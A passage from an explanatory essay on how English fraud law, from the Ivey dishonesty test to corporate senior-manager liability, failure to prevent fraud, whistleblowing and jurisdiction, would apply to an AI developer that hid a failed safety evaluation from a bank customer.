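The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Ivey v Genting* (2017). Phil Ivey, a professional gambler, won about £7.7 million at a Mayfair casino by spotting tiny differences in the patterns on the backs of the cards. He pretended to be superstitious and got the croupier to turn the valuable cards round so he could recognise them later. The casino refused to pay, and he sued. The trial judge accepted that Ivey sincerely thought this was legitimate play but found that it was cheating, and the Supreme Court agreed.

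Lord Hughes discussed dishonesty although he could have decided the case without it. He pointed out that a jury would acquit the bus passenger without the second part of the *Ghosh* test, because it is not dishonest to leave a fare unpaid if one believes the bus is free. That second part mainly helped defendants with unusual standards, and the more warped a defendant's idea of honesty was, the better his chance of acquittal. One man kept money that a bookmaker had overpaid him and said that bookmakers, unlike grocers, were fair game.

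Under *Ivey*, the jury decides what the defendant actually knew or believed about the facts, and then judges his conduct by the standards of ordinary decent people. His belief need not be reasonable, though an unreasonable belief is harder to accept as genuine. He need not have realised that other people would call his conduct dishonest.

Lawyers could still argue that criminal courts were bound by *Ghosh*, because Lord Hughes's remarks were not part of the decision. The Court of Appeal settled the point in *Barton and Booth* (2020). A jury had convicted David Barton, who owned a luxury care home, and Rosemary Booth, its general manager, of conspiring to defraud wealthy residents. They argued that the trial judge should have used the *Ghosh* test, but the Court of Appeal held that *Ivey* applied to all criminal cases and dismissed their appeals against conviction.

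The Home Office's notes to the *Fraud Act 2006* still set out the *Ghosh* test as current law. They date from the passing of the Act and are not part of it. A company lawyer who relied on them would think the staff had a defence that no longer exists.

Some lawyers regret its loss. Bindmans' *Case comment* (2021) argues that the courts now give much less weight to a defendant's own beliefs and can convict people who may not be fully culpable. According to the encyclopedia article *Ivey v Genting Casinos*, the legal scholars David Ormerod and Karl Laird have warned of uncertainty and a possible challenge under Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 7 bars punishment for conduct that was not a crime at the time and requires crimes to be defined reasonably clearly in advance.

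Bindmans' criticism is fair for beliefs about what other people consider honest, but beliefs about the facts still count. *Barton and Booth* defined "facts" broadly to include everything that led the defendant to act as he did, along with his experience and intelligence where relevant. The trial judge in that case had also told the jury, when explaining conspiracy to defraud, that dishonesty did not include acting in "a commercially or morally reprehensible manner". So a hard bargain or a boastful sales pitch is not necessarily dishonest.

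### "Everyone in the industry reports tests this way"

A defendant may say that he saw nothing wrong with what he did. That might have led to an acquittal under *Ghosh*, but it is no defence under *Ivey*. Lord Hughes saw no reason to excuse people who misjudge the standards of honesty in "high finance, market manipulation or tax evasion", and the same reasoning probably applies to claims about AI safety.

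*R v Greenstein* (1975), which Lord Hughes discussed, shows that a generally lawful practice can be used dishonestly. The defendants applied for far more newly issued shares than they could afford, expecting to receive only a fraction of them. This practice, known as stagging, was discouraged but legal. However, they had to send cheques for the full amount, which they did not have. They hoped that refunds for the shares they did not get would reach their accounts in time to cover the cheques. The trial judge told the jury to consider whether the defendants really believed the cheques would be met, but to apply its own standards to whether they had acted honestly. The Court of Appeal approved this direction.

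But when the defendant says "everyone does it", he may instead mean that he thought the bank would understand. If buyers of AI models generally knew that developers test earlier checkpoints, he might have expected the bank's engineers to read "we tested this model" with that in mind. This is a belief about a fact, so it still helps him under *Ivey*. It could even defeat the charge before the jury considers dishonesty, because he may not have known that the sentence might mislead anyone.

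The prosecution could test his claim against what other developers publish. Anthropic, for instance, specifies when it has used an earlier checkpoint, so it would be difficult to say that the whole industry mixes checkpoints without telling anyone. Even if the bank knew about the use of earlier checkpoints, it would have no reason to expect that the developer had left out a failure on the final one.

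The change from *Ghosh* to *Ivey* probably affects few defendants, since a jury would seldom have believed a seller who said he had not realised that hiding a failed test might look dishonest. But AI is a young industry, and its specialists largely set their own reporting habits. Someone who has spent years among people who all report results the same way might sincerely misjudge how this looks to outsiders, and *Ivey* removed the protection he would have had under *Ghosh*.

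### "Publishing more would have been dangerous"

The change made less difference to a defendant who says he withheld information for safety reasons, because moral conviction was not a defence under *Ghosh* either. The court said that Robin Hood and campaigners who took animals from laboratories were dishonest even if they felt morally justified, because they knew that ordinary people would consider such conduct dishonest.

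The defendant's reason for staying silent can still help to show that he was honest. Suppose a developer finds a sequence of prompts that gets past its safeguards, but leaves the exact wording out of the system card so that nobody can copy it. Most people would think it sensible to withhold that wording, or the name of a pathogen.

But the danger of disclosure has to explain the particular omission. It may be a good reason to withhold the prompts used in the twelfth evaluation, but it is a poor reason to withhold the fact that the model failed, and it does not justify telling the bank that the developer had "found it safe". The developer could have said that one evaluation had produced a failure it could not discuss in detail, or explained the result under a confidentiality agreement.

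Openness about withholding something is good evidence of honesty. In *Boggeln v Williams* (1978), which Lord Hughes also discussed, a man reconnected his electricity after the board had cut it off for late payment. The Crown Court acquitted him of dishonestly abstracting electricity, finding that he had told the board what he was doing and genuinely believed he would be able to pay. A safety manager who marks a passage "details removed for security reasons" is in a similar position, but one who deletes the row for a failed test and leaves no gap in the table has to explain why the bank was given no sign that anything was missing.

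### Gain by means of the statement

Section 5 of the *Fraud Act 2006* limits gain and loss to money or other property, including intangible property such as shares and debts. The gain or loss can be temporary. Gain includes keeping what one already has, and loss includes not getting what one might have got. The gain can be for someone else, so an employee who wants the company to win the contract intends a gain even if he earns no commission.

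The defendant must also intend to make the gain *by making the representation*. The Court of Appeal decided *R v Gilbert* (2012) on that requirement. In December 2008 Stephanie Gilbert, a director and the secretary of a dormant property company, went to Lloyds TSB with her husband and stepson to open an account for the company. Her husband told the bank that savings would help to fund the company's building projects, and she signed the application. The prosecution alleged that the family's finances were poor and that opening the account was a dishonest first step towards making money through the company. The jury convicted her.

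The prosecution never identified a specific gain. The trial judge told the jury that a bank account is not property, so getting one was not a gain, but that they could find an intended gain in the development work the account would make possible. During their deliberations, the jurors asked whether the gain had to be illegal, and he correctly told them that it did not. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the judge had not dealt properly with the link between the false statement and the gain. The jury had to be sure that Gilbert intended to make money by means of the false statement, not just that she had made it and also hoped to make money.

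The appeal judges left it to the jury to decide in each case whether the link existed, and did not rule out later or indirect gains. The CPS takes a broad view, advising that the defendant's "ultimate intention" is what matters. On its account, someone who lies to obtain information commits fraud if he intends eventually to make money by doing so. This is compatible with *Gilbert* if he had a definite plan for making money from the lie. A general hope that business would improve is probably too vague.

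### Customers, investors, officials and the public

The link between a statement and the intended gain is usually most direct when the statement is made to a customer. A developer that answers a bank's safety questions during a tender wants the bank to choose its model and pay for it. A developer that lies to stop an existing customer from cancelling wants that customer to keep paying.

A statement to investors during a funding round is similar, since its purpose is to get them to buy shares. The link to a gain is weaker for a reassuring update after the round has closed, when the company may only want to keep its shareholders calm. But an executive who concealed a failed test so that she could sell her own shares at a higher price would clearly intend a gain for herself.

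When a lie is told to an official, the prosecution often has to prove a further link between the lie and an intended gain or loss of money or property. A developer that lies to a regulator to avoid a fine intends to keep the money it would have had to pay. Prosecutors have also charged section 2 fraud over a lie to a public body where there was no obvious payment. A learner driver was charged because someone impersonated him at a theory test centre in 2009, in a case whose appeal Lord Justice Moses called "extraordinary". A theory test pass is not money or property, so such a charge has to depend on some further gain or loss that the defendant had in mind.

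An attempt to influence policy is even harder to link to a gain. Suppose a developer falsely tells ministers that all its models passed their safety evaluations, hoping that they will postpone a law on compulsory testing. The delay itself is not property, but the prosecution could argue that the developer wanted to keep the money it would otherwise have spent on complying. That saving would depend on what ministers decided, when Parliament acted and what the law required, so the link would be at least as tenuous as the one in *Gilbert*. It would be much stronger if someone at the developer had written an internal memo calculating that a year's delay would save £5 million and proposing the false statement as a way to obtain that saving.

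Intending to gain a better reputation is not enough by itself, so a chief executive who exaggerates her company's testing in a conference speech only to impress other scientists does not commit fraud. Goodwill, meaning a business's power to attract customers, is a form of property in English law, and a prosecutor might try to rely on that. Proving that she expected the speech to bring in sales would be simpler.

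Intent to gain is also difficult to prove for published system cards, because they may be written for researchers, regulators, journalists and customers at once. A plan for the sales team to quote the misleading passage to banks would be good evidence of an intended gain.

### Three people who might have written the sentence

In the invented case, any of several employees could have written the sentence that the developer sent to the bank. The writer's state of mind could determine whether the case ends in a conviction or an acquittal.

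Suppose the sentence came from an account manager who had seen a list of eleven passes and did not know about the twelfth evaluation. He wanted the contract, so he intended a gain. But he did not know that the developer was concealing a failure, and the prosecution could not normally attribute his colleagues' knowledge to him. He should be acquitted unless he deliberately avoided finding out, or knew something else that made the sentence misleading. For example, he might have known that all eleven tests were run on an earlier checkpoint. The jury would then have to consider whether he thought the versions were equivalent and whether he realised that the bank might assume the tests were run on the version for sale.

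The head of evaluations is a harder case. She knew about the failure but believed that a bug in the scoring software would have failed any model, making the twelfth evaluation invalid. If she was right, the result was no evidence about this model, and the chance that it was unsafe would have stayed at 5 per cent in the earlier calculation. If she thought the test was as likely to have worked as not, the chance would have risen to about 8 per cent. A genuine belief in the bug would be a strong answer to the allegation that she hid a meaningful failure, even if other experts thought her wrong.

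However, if the twelfth evaluation was invalid, the developer had no valid result for the version it was selling, because no other evaluation had used the release version. Her statement that it had tested "this model" would then depend entirely on the earlier checkpoint, and she would need to have believed that the two versions were similar enough for the eleven passes to apply to the release version. The prosecution would ask why she did not fix the bug and run the test again. It would also ask whether the same software had scored the eleven passes and, if so, why she had trusted it then.

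The sales director knew about the failure and feared that the bank would withdraw if it found out. His fear shows that he expected the result to matter to the bank. It does not prove that he thought the model was unsafe, since people may worry about how a customer will react to a result they consider meaningless. But it makes it hard for him to claim he did not realise the omission might mislead. The link between the statement and the intended gain, which was missing in *Gilbert*, is also present here, because he wrote the sentence to stop the bank from leaving. Unless he had some other explanation, a jury would probably find him dishonest as well.

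His best defence would be that the head of evaluations had told him about the bug and he believed her. That defence would be much stronger if he heard her explanation before writing to the bank than if he wrote first and asked her afterwards whether anything might be wrong with the test.

### Evidence of what they were thinking

Defendants rarely admit dishonesty, so the jury has to infer it from what they did and wrote. Hall Ellis' *civil fraud dishonesty*, a law firm's page on civil claims, stresses the background to a statement, including emails, conversations, meetings and what each side knew at the time. A developer's electronic records may be unusually detailed because its staff write software, run tests and edit documents on systems that record who did what and when.

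| Record | What it might show about the account manager | What it might show about the head of evaluations | What it might show about the sales director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Whether he opened the twelfth result | When she first saw the failure | Whether he saw it before writing to the bank |
| Drafts and edit history | Whether he copied approved wording or changed it | Whether she removed the failure from a table, and what reason she gave | Whether he deleted a warning or qualification |
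| Messages | Whether he asked about missing results or avoided the subject | Whether she told colleagues about the bug at the time | Whether he discussed how the bank would react |
| Test code and reruns | Usually very little | Whether the bug existed and whether she tried to fix it | Whether he stopped or delayed a rerun |
| Sign-off records | What information he had when he sent the sentence | Whether she approved the release without conditions | Whether he approved the wording after learning of the failure |
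| Internal dissent | Whether anyone warned him | Whether other evaluators disputed the bug, and how she replied | Whether he overruled staff who wanted to tell the bank |

*Barton and Booth* shows how conflicting records can be used as evidence of dishonesty. Barton's solicitors claimed £202,686.61 in unpaid fees from a trust that paid for one resident's care, although he had put the figure at £49,705.51 two months earlier. He said the solicitors had misunderstood him, but the jury convicted him of fraud over the claim. In an AI case, a comparable discrepancy would be between an internal report that described the twelfth evaluation as "failed" and a customer report the following week that omitted it.

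Records made after the event deserve more suspicion. Barton relied on an agreement for one resident's lifelong care, but the paperwork supporting it was signed only after the police investigation had begun. A memo about a scoring bug is much more persuasive if the head of evaluations wrote it on the day of the failure than if she wrote it after the bank complained. If she stays silent when the police question her and first mentions the bug at trial, the judge could allow the jury to count that silence against her, provided she could reasonably have been expected to mention it earlier.

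Authorship can be uncertain even in a short document. In *Gilbert*, the bank employee who completed the form said that she had not written the word "savings" on it and did not know who had. The Court of Appeal did not think this was fatal, because Gilbert's husband admitted telling the bank about savings and Gilbert had signed the application. If dozens of people edited a system card, it might be much harder to establish who chose a misleading phrase and whether the person who signed off the card had noticed it.

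Internal dissent can be evidence for or against dishonesty. An evaluator's message that "we have to tell the bank about this" would show that the sales director had considered the problem before he wrote. But experts often disagree about tests, and he might honestly have preferred the head of evaluations' opinion to the junior evaluator's. It would be more damaging if he had replied that the evaluator was right but that the contract mattered more.

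A lawyer's approval does not prove that a defendant was honest either. Barton said his legal adviser had told him he could take back a Rolls-Royce he had sold to a resident who later died, but the jury convicted him of stealing it. Legal advice can support a defendant's claim to have acted honestly, but its value depends on what he told the lawyer. A lawyer's approval of the sentence to the bank would have given the sales director very little protection if the lawyer had not heard about the failed evaluation.

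In *R v Landy* (1981), a banking fraud case that Lord Hughes quoted at length, the Court of Appeal warned jurors not to assume that a defendant must have known something merely because they would have known it in his place. But they may consider what someone of his intelligence and experience would have realised. An experienced head of evaluations would find it hard to claim she had not understood the importance of a failure on the release version, while a new account manager with no technical training might plausibly say so.

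The prosecution must make the jury sure of each part of the offence, which is the modern wording of "beyond reasonable doubt". The head of evaluations does not have to prove that there was a bug, or that she believed in one. The jurors must acquit her if they think she probably invented the explanation later but accept that it may have been her honest view at the time, provided that nothing else she knew made the sentence misleading. A civil judge needs to decide only what is more likely than not, so the bank might win a claim for deceit on the same evidence if it had lost money by relying on her statement.

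## Which companies and people could be charged, and where

If a jury convicted the sales director of fraud for telling the bank that the developer had tested "this model" and found it safe, he could go to prison for up to ten years. The £40 million, however, would have gone to his employer. Until recently, an English court could seldom convict a large company of a crime like his. Parliament has made it much easier, in three steps between December 2023 and June 2026.

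### The directing mind and the Barclays case

A company has no mind of its own, so the courts had to decide whose knowledge and dishonesty counted as the company's. Under *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), only the people who were its "directing mind and will" counted, which usually meant the board. In that case, a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager should have noticed, but the House of Lords held that he was too junior for his failure to count as Tesco's.

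The rule could protect a company even when prosecutors accused its chief executive, as in the High Court case *The Serious Fraud Office v Barclays Plc & Anor* (2018). During the 2008 banking crisis, Barclays raised more than £11 billion in two rounds from investors who included Qatari entities. The prospectus for the first round gave the investors' commission as 1.5 per cent. The Serious Fraud Office alleged that the Qatari investors had insisted on 3.25 per cent, and that senior executives paid the difference through a sham £42 million advisory services agreement. It alleged that a second agreement, for £280 million, served the same purpose in the second round.

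The SFO charged Barclays and several executives, including the chief executive, John Varley. Lord Justice Davis had to assume that the allegations were true, but he still refused to let the case against the bank go ahead. The executives had negotiated with the Qatari investors, but the board and its finance committee had kept the final say over the fundraising. The executives therefore lacked the "entire autonomy to do the deal" that they needed to be the bank's directing mind for this purpose. Varley's knowledge did not count as the board's either. The SFO never proved its allegations against anyone. The courts cleared Varley in 2019, and the last three defendants were acquitted in February 2020, according to Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who represented Barclays.

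Critics said this rule favoured large companies, whose boards delegate more. Lord Justice Davis saw some force in that, but he thought the rule gave a degree of certainty, and he pointed out that innocent shareholders would in practice bear any fine.

An AI developer could have benefited in the same way. Suppose a committee decides when to release each model and approves the system card, and the head of research hides the twelfth result from the committee. Under the old rule, this deception would have helped protect the company from conviction.

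### The senior-manager rule

In *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, Horder (2025) describes the Act as Parliament's first significant change to the common-law principles in this area. Section 196 made an organisation guilty of fraud, or another listed economic crime, if one of its senior managers committed it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing or organising "the whole or a substantial part" of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to do so.

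Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced section 196 on 29 June 2026. It keeps the same definition of a senior manager and extends the rule to every criminal offence, which changes little for fraud. Section 196 should still govern statements made between December 2023 and the changeover, because a repeal does not normally cancel existing liability. Prosecutors still need to identify a directing mind for earlier statements.

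A company can be liable for a manager's crime even if it did not authorise the crime. According to Travers Smith, the government's explanatory notes say it is enough that the act was of a type the manager had authority to do, or that a person in that position would ordinarily do. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) gives the example of a chief financial officer who lies about the company's finances. Answering a bank's questions about the product is likewise part of a sales director's job.

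The rule is harsh in some ways. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out that the manager need not have meant to benefit the company, and that good compliance procedures are no defence. The company could be guilty of a fraud of which it was the victim. In the Barclays case, Lord Justice Davis thought it "surely extraordinary" that the bank might be guilty of conspiracy even if its finance committee had stepped in and stopped the fundraising. The new rule seems to produce that result, because if two senior managers agree to mislead a customer, both they and the company have already committed conspiracy, even if the board stops them in time.

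Prosecutors had brought no cases under the senior-manager rule by July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke, so no court has decided how far the definition of a senior manager extends.

### Heads of safety and communications

Job titles do not determine who is a senior manager. Osborne Clarke suggests the term could cover heads of business divisions, regional managers, and senior finance and human resources staff. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 uses almost the same words, and its explanatory notes include people in strategic or regulatory compliance roles.

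A head of safety will therefore often qualify, because developing and releasing models is a substantial part of what a developer does, and someone who can stop a release has a significant role in managing it. The case is weaker for a head of safety who only gives advice that others can ignore. The leader of a small evaluation team, who runs tests and reports the results to more senior staff, probably does not qualify.

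A head of communications is a more doubtful case. Publicity is usually a small part of a developer's work, and writing about a release is different from deciding on it. But if she sits on the executive committee and helps decide when to launch models, a prosecutor could argue that she has a significant role in running the whole business. The sales director would be an easier case if he ran all the company's sales. If he ran one team out of ten, the company could reasonably argue that his team was not a substantial part of its activities.

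### When one employee knows and another writes

Suppose the head of evaluations knows that the model failed, and the head of communications, who does not know this, writes that the developer "found it safe". Section 250 applies only if an individual senior manager commits an offence, and a prosecutor cannot normally combine one person's knowledge with another person's words. After the Southall rail crash of 1997, the Court of Appeal took a similar approach to manslaughter at common law, holding that a company could not be guilty unless an identified individual was. If nobody at the developer was dishonest, the developer has not committed fraud, even if poor communication between its departments led to the false statement.

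It would be different if the person who knew had used the other to make the statement. Suppose the sales director deletes the twelfth row from the results and gives the shortened table to the head of communications, who relies on it in good faith. English law generally treats someone who commits a crime through an innocent person as having committed it himself. He would also risk conviction if he approved her draft knowing it was misleading. If he saw the draft and said nothing, the case against him would be much weaker, unless checking it was part of his job.

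This leaves a gap that a company might try to exploit by keeping bad results from its communications staff. But whoever set up that arrangement would know that the resulting statements might be misleading. If that person was a senior manager who wanted the sales, the company could be guilty through that manager.

### Failure to prevent fraud, step by step

The senior-manager rule does not help a prosecutor if an ordinary salesperson told the lie. The offence of failure to prevent fraud, created by the same 2023 Act, was designed for that case. It came into effect on 1 September 2025 and does not apply to earlier frauds (Home Office, *Offence of 'failure to prevent fraud' introduced by ECCTA*, 2024). A company can commit the offence even if its directors and managers did not know about the fraud. The Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), explains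 what a prosecutor must prove.

The organisation must be large, meaning it met at least two of three conditions in the financial year before the fraud: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and total assets above £18 million. The figures include its subsidiaries anywhere in the world. The best-known AI developers would qualify. A start-up with £900 million from investors, 150 employees and £10 million in sales would not, because it meets only the condition on assets. If it won the £40 million contract by fraud, the offence would still not cover that fraud, because only the previous year's turnover counts. The senior-manager rule would still apply to the start-up because that rule has no size threshold.

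The person who committed the fraud must be associated with the organisation. Associated persons are employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services for the organisation or on its behalf, such as a publicity agency that writes its launch page. An outside laboratory that a developer pays to test a model is probably not an associated person, because the Home Office excludes people who provide services *to* an organisation, such as external lawyers and engineers.

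However, the laboratory could itself be liable. In one Home Office example, the manager of an overseas laboratory falsifies efficiency tests on a British manufacturer's heating appliances so that they qualify for government grants. The laboratory's owner could be guilty because the manager meant to benefit its client, the manufacturer. A large private evaluator whose staff falsified a safety result for an AI developer would be in much the same position. The UK AI Security Institute would not be liable, because the offence does not apply to government departments.

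The prosecution must also prove the underlying fraud to the criminal standard, even if it never charges the person who committed it, so it still faces all the difficulties of proving an individual's dishonesty. If the email was written by an account manager who honestly believed in the eleven passes, his employer's poor controls do not make it a basis for this offence.

Finally, the person must have intended to benefit the organisation or its clients, though this need not be the main motive. A salesperson who lies to earn commission also intends the company to make the sale, because the commission depends on it. No one has to actually benefit, so it makes no difference if the bank buys another model. In another Home Office example, a company's technical head falsifies pollution data for the Environment Agency so that the company can avoid penalties. The case would be similar if an engineer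 falsified a safety test to spare a developer a regulator's fine.

An organisation has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable fraud-prevention procedures, or that it was reasonable to have none. The Home Office warns that failing even to assess the risk will rarely be reasonable. Whether an organisation followed the Home Office's guidance does not by itself determine whether it is convicted. A convicted organisation faces a fine, which has no upper limit in England and Wales.

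A news search in early December 2026 found no charge under this offence. Fifteen months is a short time for a fraud investigation, so the lack of charges is weak evidence of how prosecutors will use the offence.

### Reasonable procedures for a system card

The Home Office organises its advice around six principles. It does not discuss system cards, but the principles are easy enough to apply to them.

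| Principle | What a developer might do |
|---|---|
| Top-level commitment | The board states that it will delay a launch or lose a contract before it lets staff mislead anyone about testing |
| Risk assessment | Staff identify who could alter or omit a result, and when the pressure is greatest, such as before a launch, a large tender or a share sale |
| Proportionate procedures | Someone outside sales checks the card against the test records and can stop its publication |
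| Due diligence | The developer vets agencies and resellers that describe its models, and writes anti-fraud terms into their contracts |
| Communication and training | Sales staff learn what each result means, and evaluators know how to object to a misleading summary |
| Monitoring and review | The developer compares recent customer answers with the card, and reviews its procedures after any correction |

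A complete register of tests would probably help most. Staff would enter each evaluation before running it, with the checkpoint and safeguards it used, and nobody could delete an entry. Anyone who left a test out of the card would have to record a reason and sign it. In the invented case, a reviewer would have found twelve tests in the register and eleven in the card. The developer would also need to control what its staff tell customers, because a sales director can ignore an accurate card and write his own email.

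Developers that use AI to draft their cards should follow the advice in WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026), which tells companies to have a person check AI-drafted statements against the original information and to keep the prompts, drafts and approvals. In the law firm's example, a finance director approves an AI-drafted announcement that a project has become a profitable contract, knowing that nobody has signed the contract. He could not excuse himself by blaming the software. A prompt asking for a positive account could also become evidence against the person who wrote it.

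WilmerHale also suggests that approving AI text without checking it may indicate dishonesty. That inference is fair if the person recognised a real risk that this particular text was misleading and hoped to profit from it, but not if a busy manager trusted a plausible draft.

### Directors who consent or look the other way

Under section 12 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, a director, manager, secretary or similar officer can be guilty of a fraud their company committed if they consented to it or connived at it. Consent means knowing what is happening and agreeing to it. Connivance is usually closer to knowing and letting it happen. Failing to supervise staff properly is not enough.

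"Manager" has a narrow meaning in provisions like section 12. In *R v Boal* (1992), the Court of Appeal held that it referred to people with real power to decide company policy, and that the assistant general manager of a bookshop might not qualify. A head of safety could therefore be a senior manager under section 250 without being a manager under section 12.

Suppose the sales director tells the chief executive that he will withhold the twelfth result from the bank, and the chief executive replies, "Fine, but get it signed by Friday." If the sales director is a senior manager, the company is also guilty of his fraud, and the chief executive is guilty for consenting to it. If he is too junior to count as one, the prosecution could argue instead that the chief executive encouraged the fraud and was a party to it. If that argument succeeded, the company would be guilty through the chief executive.

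Section 12 does not apply to failure to prevent fraud, which is an offence under a different Act. The Home Office says nobody is personally liable merely for failing to prevent someone else's fraud.

### Investigators, prosecutors and deferred prosecutions

The police investigate most frauds, and the CPS decides whether to prosecute. The SFO both investigates and prosecutes, but only in a small number of serious or complex cases. It can also compel people to answer questions and produce documents. The SFO might consider a case about a disputed evaluation behind a £40 million contract, especially if the developer had also misled investors. The Financial Conduct Authority can prosecute some frauds connected with financial markets.

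The CPS and the SFO issued joint guidance on prosecuting companies in August 2025. DLA Piper's *SFO and CPS publish joint corporate prosecution guidance* (2025) quotes the SFO's director, Nick Ephgrave, warning companies to "get their house in order or be ready to face investigation". Prosecutors must still decide whether a case is in the public interest. According to Osborne Clarke, an effective compliance programme, a clean record and an offence committed by individuals in isolation all count against prosecuting a company. Good procedures can therefore make a developer less likely to be prosecuted even under the senior-manager rule, where they are no defence.

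The bank or a campaign group could also bring a private prosecution. Neither would have the SFO's powers to compel evidence, so an outsider without access to internal records would struggle to prove what anyone knew. The Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the CPS, can take over a private case and stop it. The government was reviewing private prosecutions when the Home Office published its guidance.

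A company may avoid conviction through a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA). The prosecutor brings a charge but suspends it while the company meets agreed terms, such as paying a penalty, compensating victims and improving its controls. A judge must first decide that the agreement is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. The prosecutor drops the case if the company keeps to the terms, but the prosecution can resume if it breaks them. DPAs are available in England and Wales for both fraud and failure to prevent fraud, but only to organisations.

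In its *SFO Cooperation Guidance* (2025, updated 13 October 2026), the Serious Fraud Office promises to invite a company that reports itself promptly and co-operates fully to negotiate a DPA, unless there are exceptional circumstances. The company can report before it finishes its own investigation. A developer whose lawyers found the deleted row would therefore have a strong reason to report it to the SFO before the bank did. However, Law360's *The Top White-Collar Crime Cases In 2026* (2026) describes a DPA from the first half of the year as the SFO's first in several years.

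A deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) is weak evidence that any particular employee committed a crime, because a company may have good commercial reasons to settle a case that a jury would have rejected. In 2017 Tesco's supermarket subsidiary agreed to pay a penalty of about £129 million under a DPA concerning overstated profits. Prosecutors charged three of its former executives, and the courts acquitted all of them.

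### Employees who report a suspected fraud

A safety evaluator who suspects fraud can report it without waiting for a prosecutor to agree. The Employment Rights Act 1996 bars employers from dismissing or otherwise punishing a worker for making a protected disclosure. To qualify, the worker must disclose information, not just make a general complaint, and must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show wrongdoing, such as a crime or a breach of a legal obligation.

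A whistleblower's belief can be reasonable even if it is wrong. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), a lecturer reported a colleague's remarks to the police because he believed they were criminal. The Court of Appeal held that the law could protect him even if the remarks did not amount to the crime he suspected. An evaluator who knew that the release version had failed, and then read that the developer had "found it safe", might reasonably suspect fraud. She would not lose protection if the police took no action, or if a jury later accepted the explanation about the scoring bug. If she already knew about the bug and had no reason to doubt it, her belief would be harder to defend.

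Her protection also depends on whom she tells. Telling her employer is simplest. She can also go to an official body on a government list, such as the SFO for serious or complex fraud, if she reasonably believes that the matter falls within its remit and that what she says is substantially true. The conditions for going to a journalist, or directly to the bank, are stricter. A confidentiality agreement cannot prevent a protected disclosure, but this does not entitle her to publish everything she knows. She would seldom need to reveal how to defeat a model's safeguards in order to report a missing test result.

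The law protects whistleblowers from retaliation but does not provide for paying them, though that may change. In October 2026 the government said it would press ahead with plans to pay them, according to Law360's *SFO Opens Direct Line To Speed Corporate Self-Reporting*. Law360's *Whistleblower Plan Looms Over Search For Next SFO Chief* describes the reforms as controversial and still under consideration.

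### If the developer is based in London

Suppose the developer is a London company with 600 employees and £200 million in turnover, and that its sales director wrote to the bank in October 2026. If he was dishonest, he is guilty of fraud. If he also ran all the company's sales, he was almost certainly a senior manager, so the company is guilty of the same offence and cannot defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The conviction could harm the company more than the fine. Slaughter and May notes the risk that public bodies will exclude a convicted company from their contracts, and thinks this risk may be greater after a conviction for fraud than after one for failing to prevent it.

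If a junior salesperson told the lie, the natural charge against the company is failure to prevent fraud. The trial would then be partly about the developer's controls. The developer could argue that it had taken reasonable precautions if it had a good register, independent checks and approved wording for customers, and the employee ignored them. It would struggle to argue this if it had let sales staff describe safety tests however they liked.

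If the innocent account manager wrote the sentence and nobody deliberately misled him, neither he nor the company is guilty. The bank could still have a civil claim for misrepresentation if it relied on what he wrote.

### If the developer is based in California

Suppose the developer has its headquarters in San Francisco and the sales director emailed the bank from there. English courts could still try him, whatever his nationality. Under the Criminal Justice Act 1993, they have jurisdiction over fraud if an event that the prosecution must prove took place in England or Wales. The Act treats a message sent from abroad to a place in England or Wales as a communication there.

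Jurisdiction is less straightforward for a system card on an American website, because the developer has not obviously sent it to anyone in England. The Act also gives the courts jurisdiction if an intended gain or loss actually occurs in England or Wales. The Home Office stresses that an intended gain or loss in the UK is not enough if no part of the fraud took place there. An English court could therefore probably hear the case if the London bank relied on the card and lost money, but probably not if the bank read the card, ignored it and bought nothing.

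Foreign companies can also be liable under both of the newer rules. Section 250 expressly covers bodies incorporated outside the UK, and O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) advises that certain non-UK companies fall within it. There is an exception only if all the conduct took place abroad and the company would not have committed the offence by doing the same thing itself. A misleading email to London would not meet the second condition, because English fraud law covers it whether an individual or a company sends it.

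Failure to prevent fraud requires a link to the UK, which can be an act in the UK that formed part of the fraud, or an actual gain or loss there. An email to a London bank should be enough. The size test uses the Californian company's worldwide figures, so having only ten employees in Britain would not exempt it. If the company's London subsidiary had handled the sale, and one of the subsidiary's employees had lied to benefit the parent, the parent could be liable for failing to prevent the fraud.

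Bringing the case would be harder than establishing jurisdiction. The UK could ask the United States to extradite the sales director but not the company, and the English authorities might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Britain. The SFO would also need help from the American authorities to get documents kept abroad. In a 2021 case about the American company KBR, the Supreme Court held that the SFO could not use its compulsory powers to make a foreign company with no UK presence hand over such documents. The American authorities might prefer to bring their own case.

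A London office would make the investigation much easier, because police could search it and interview its staff. Those staff could also use British whistleblower law, which can protect reports of wrongdoing anywhere in the world. An evaluator who lived and worked in San Francisco would normally have to rely on American protection, including California's SB 53.
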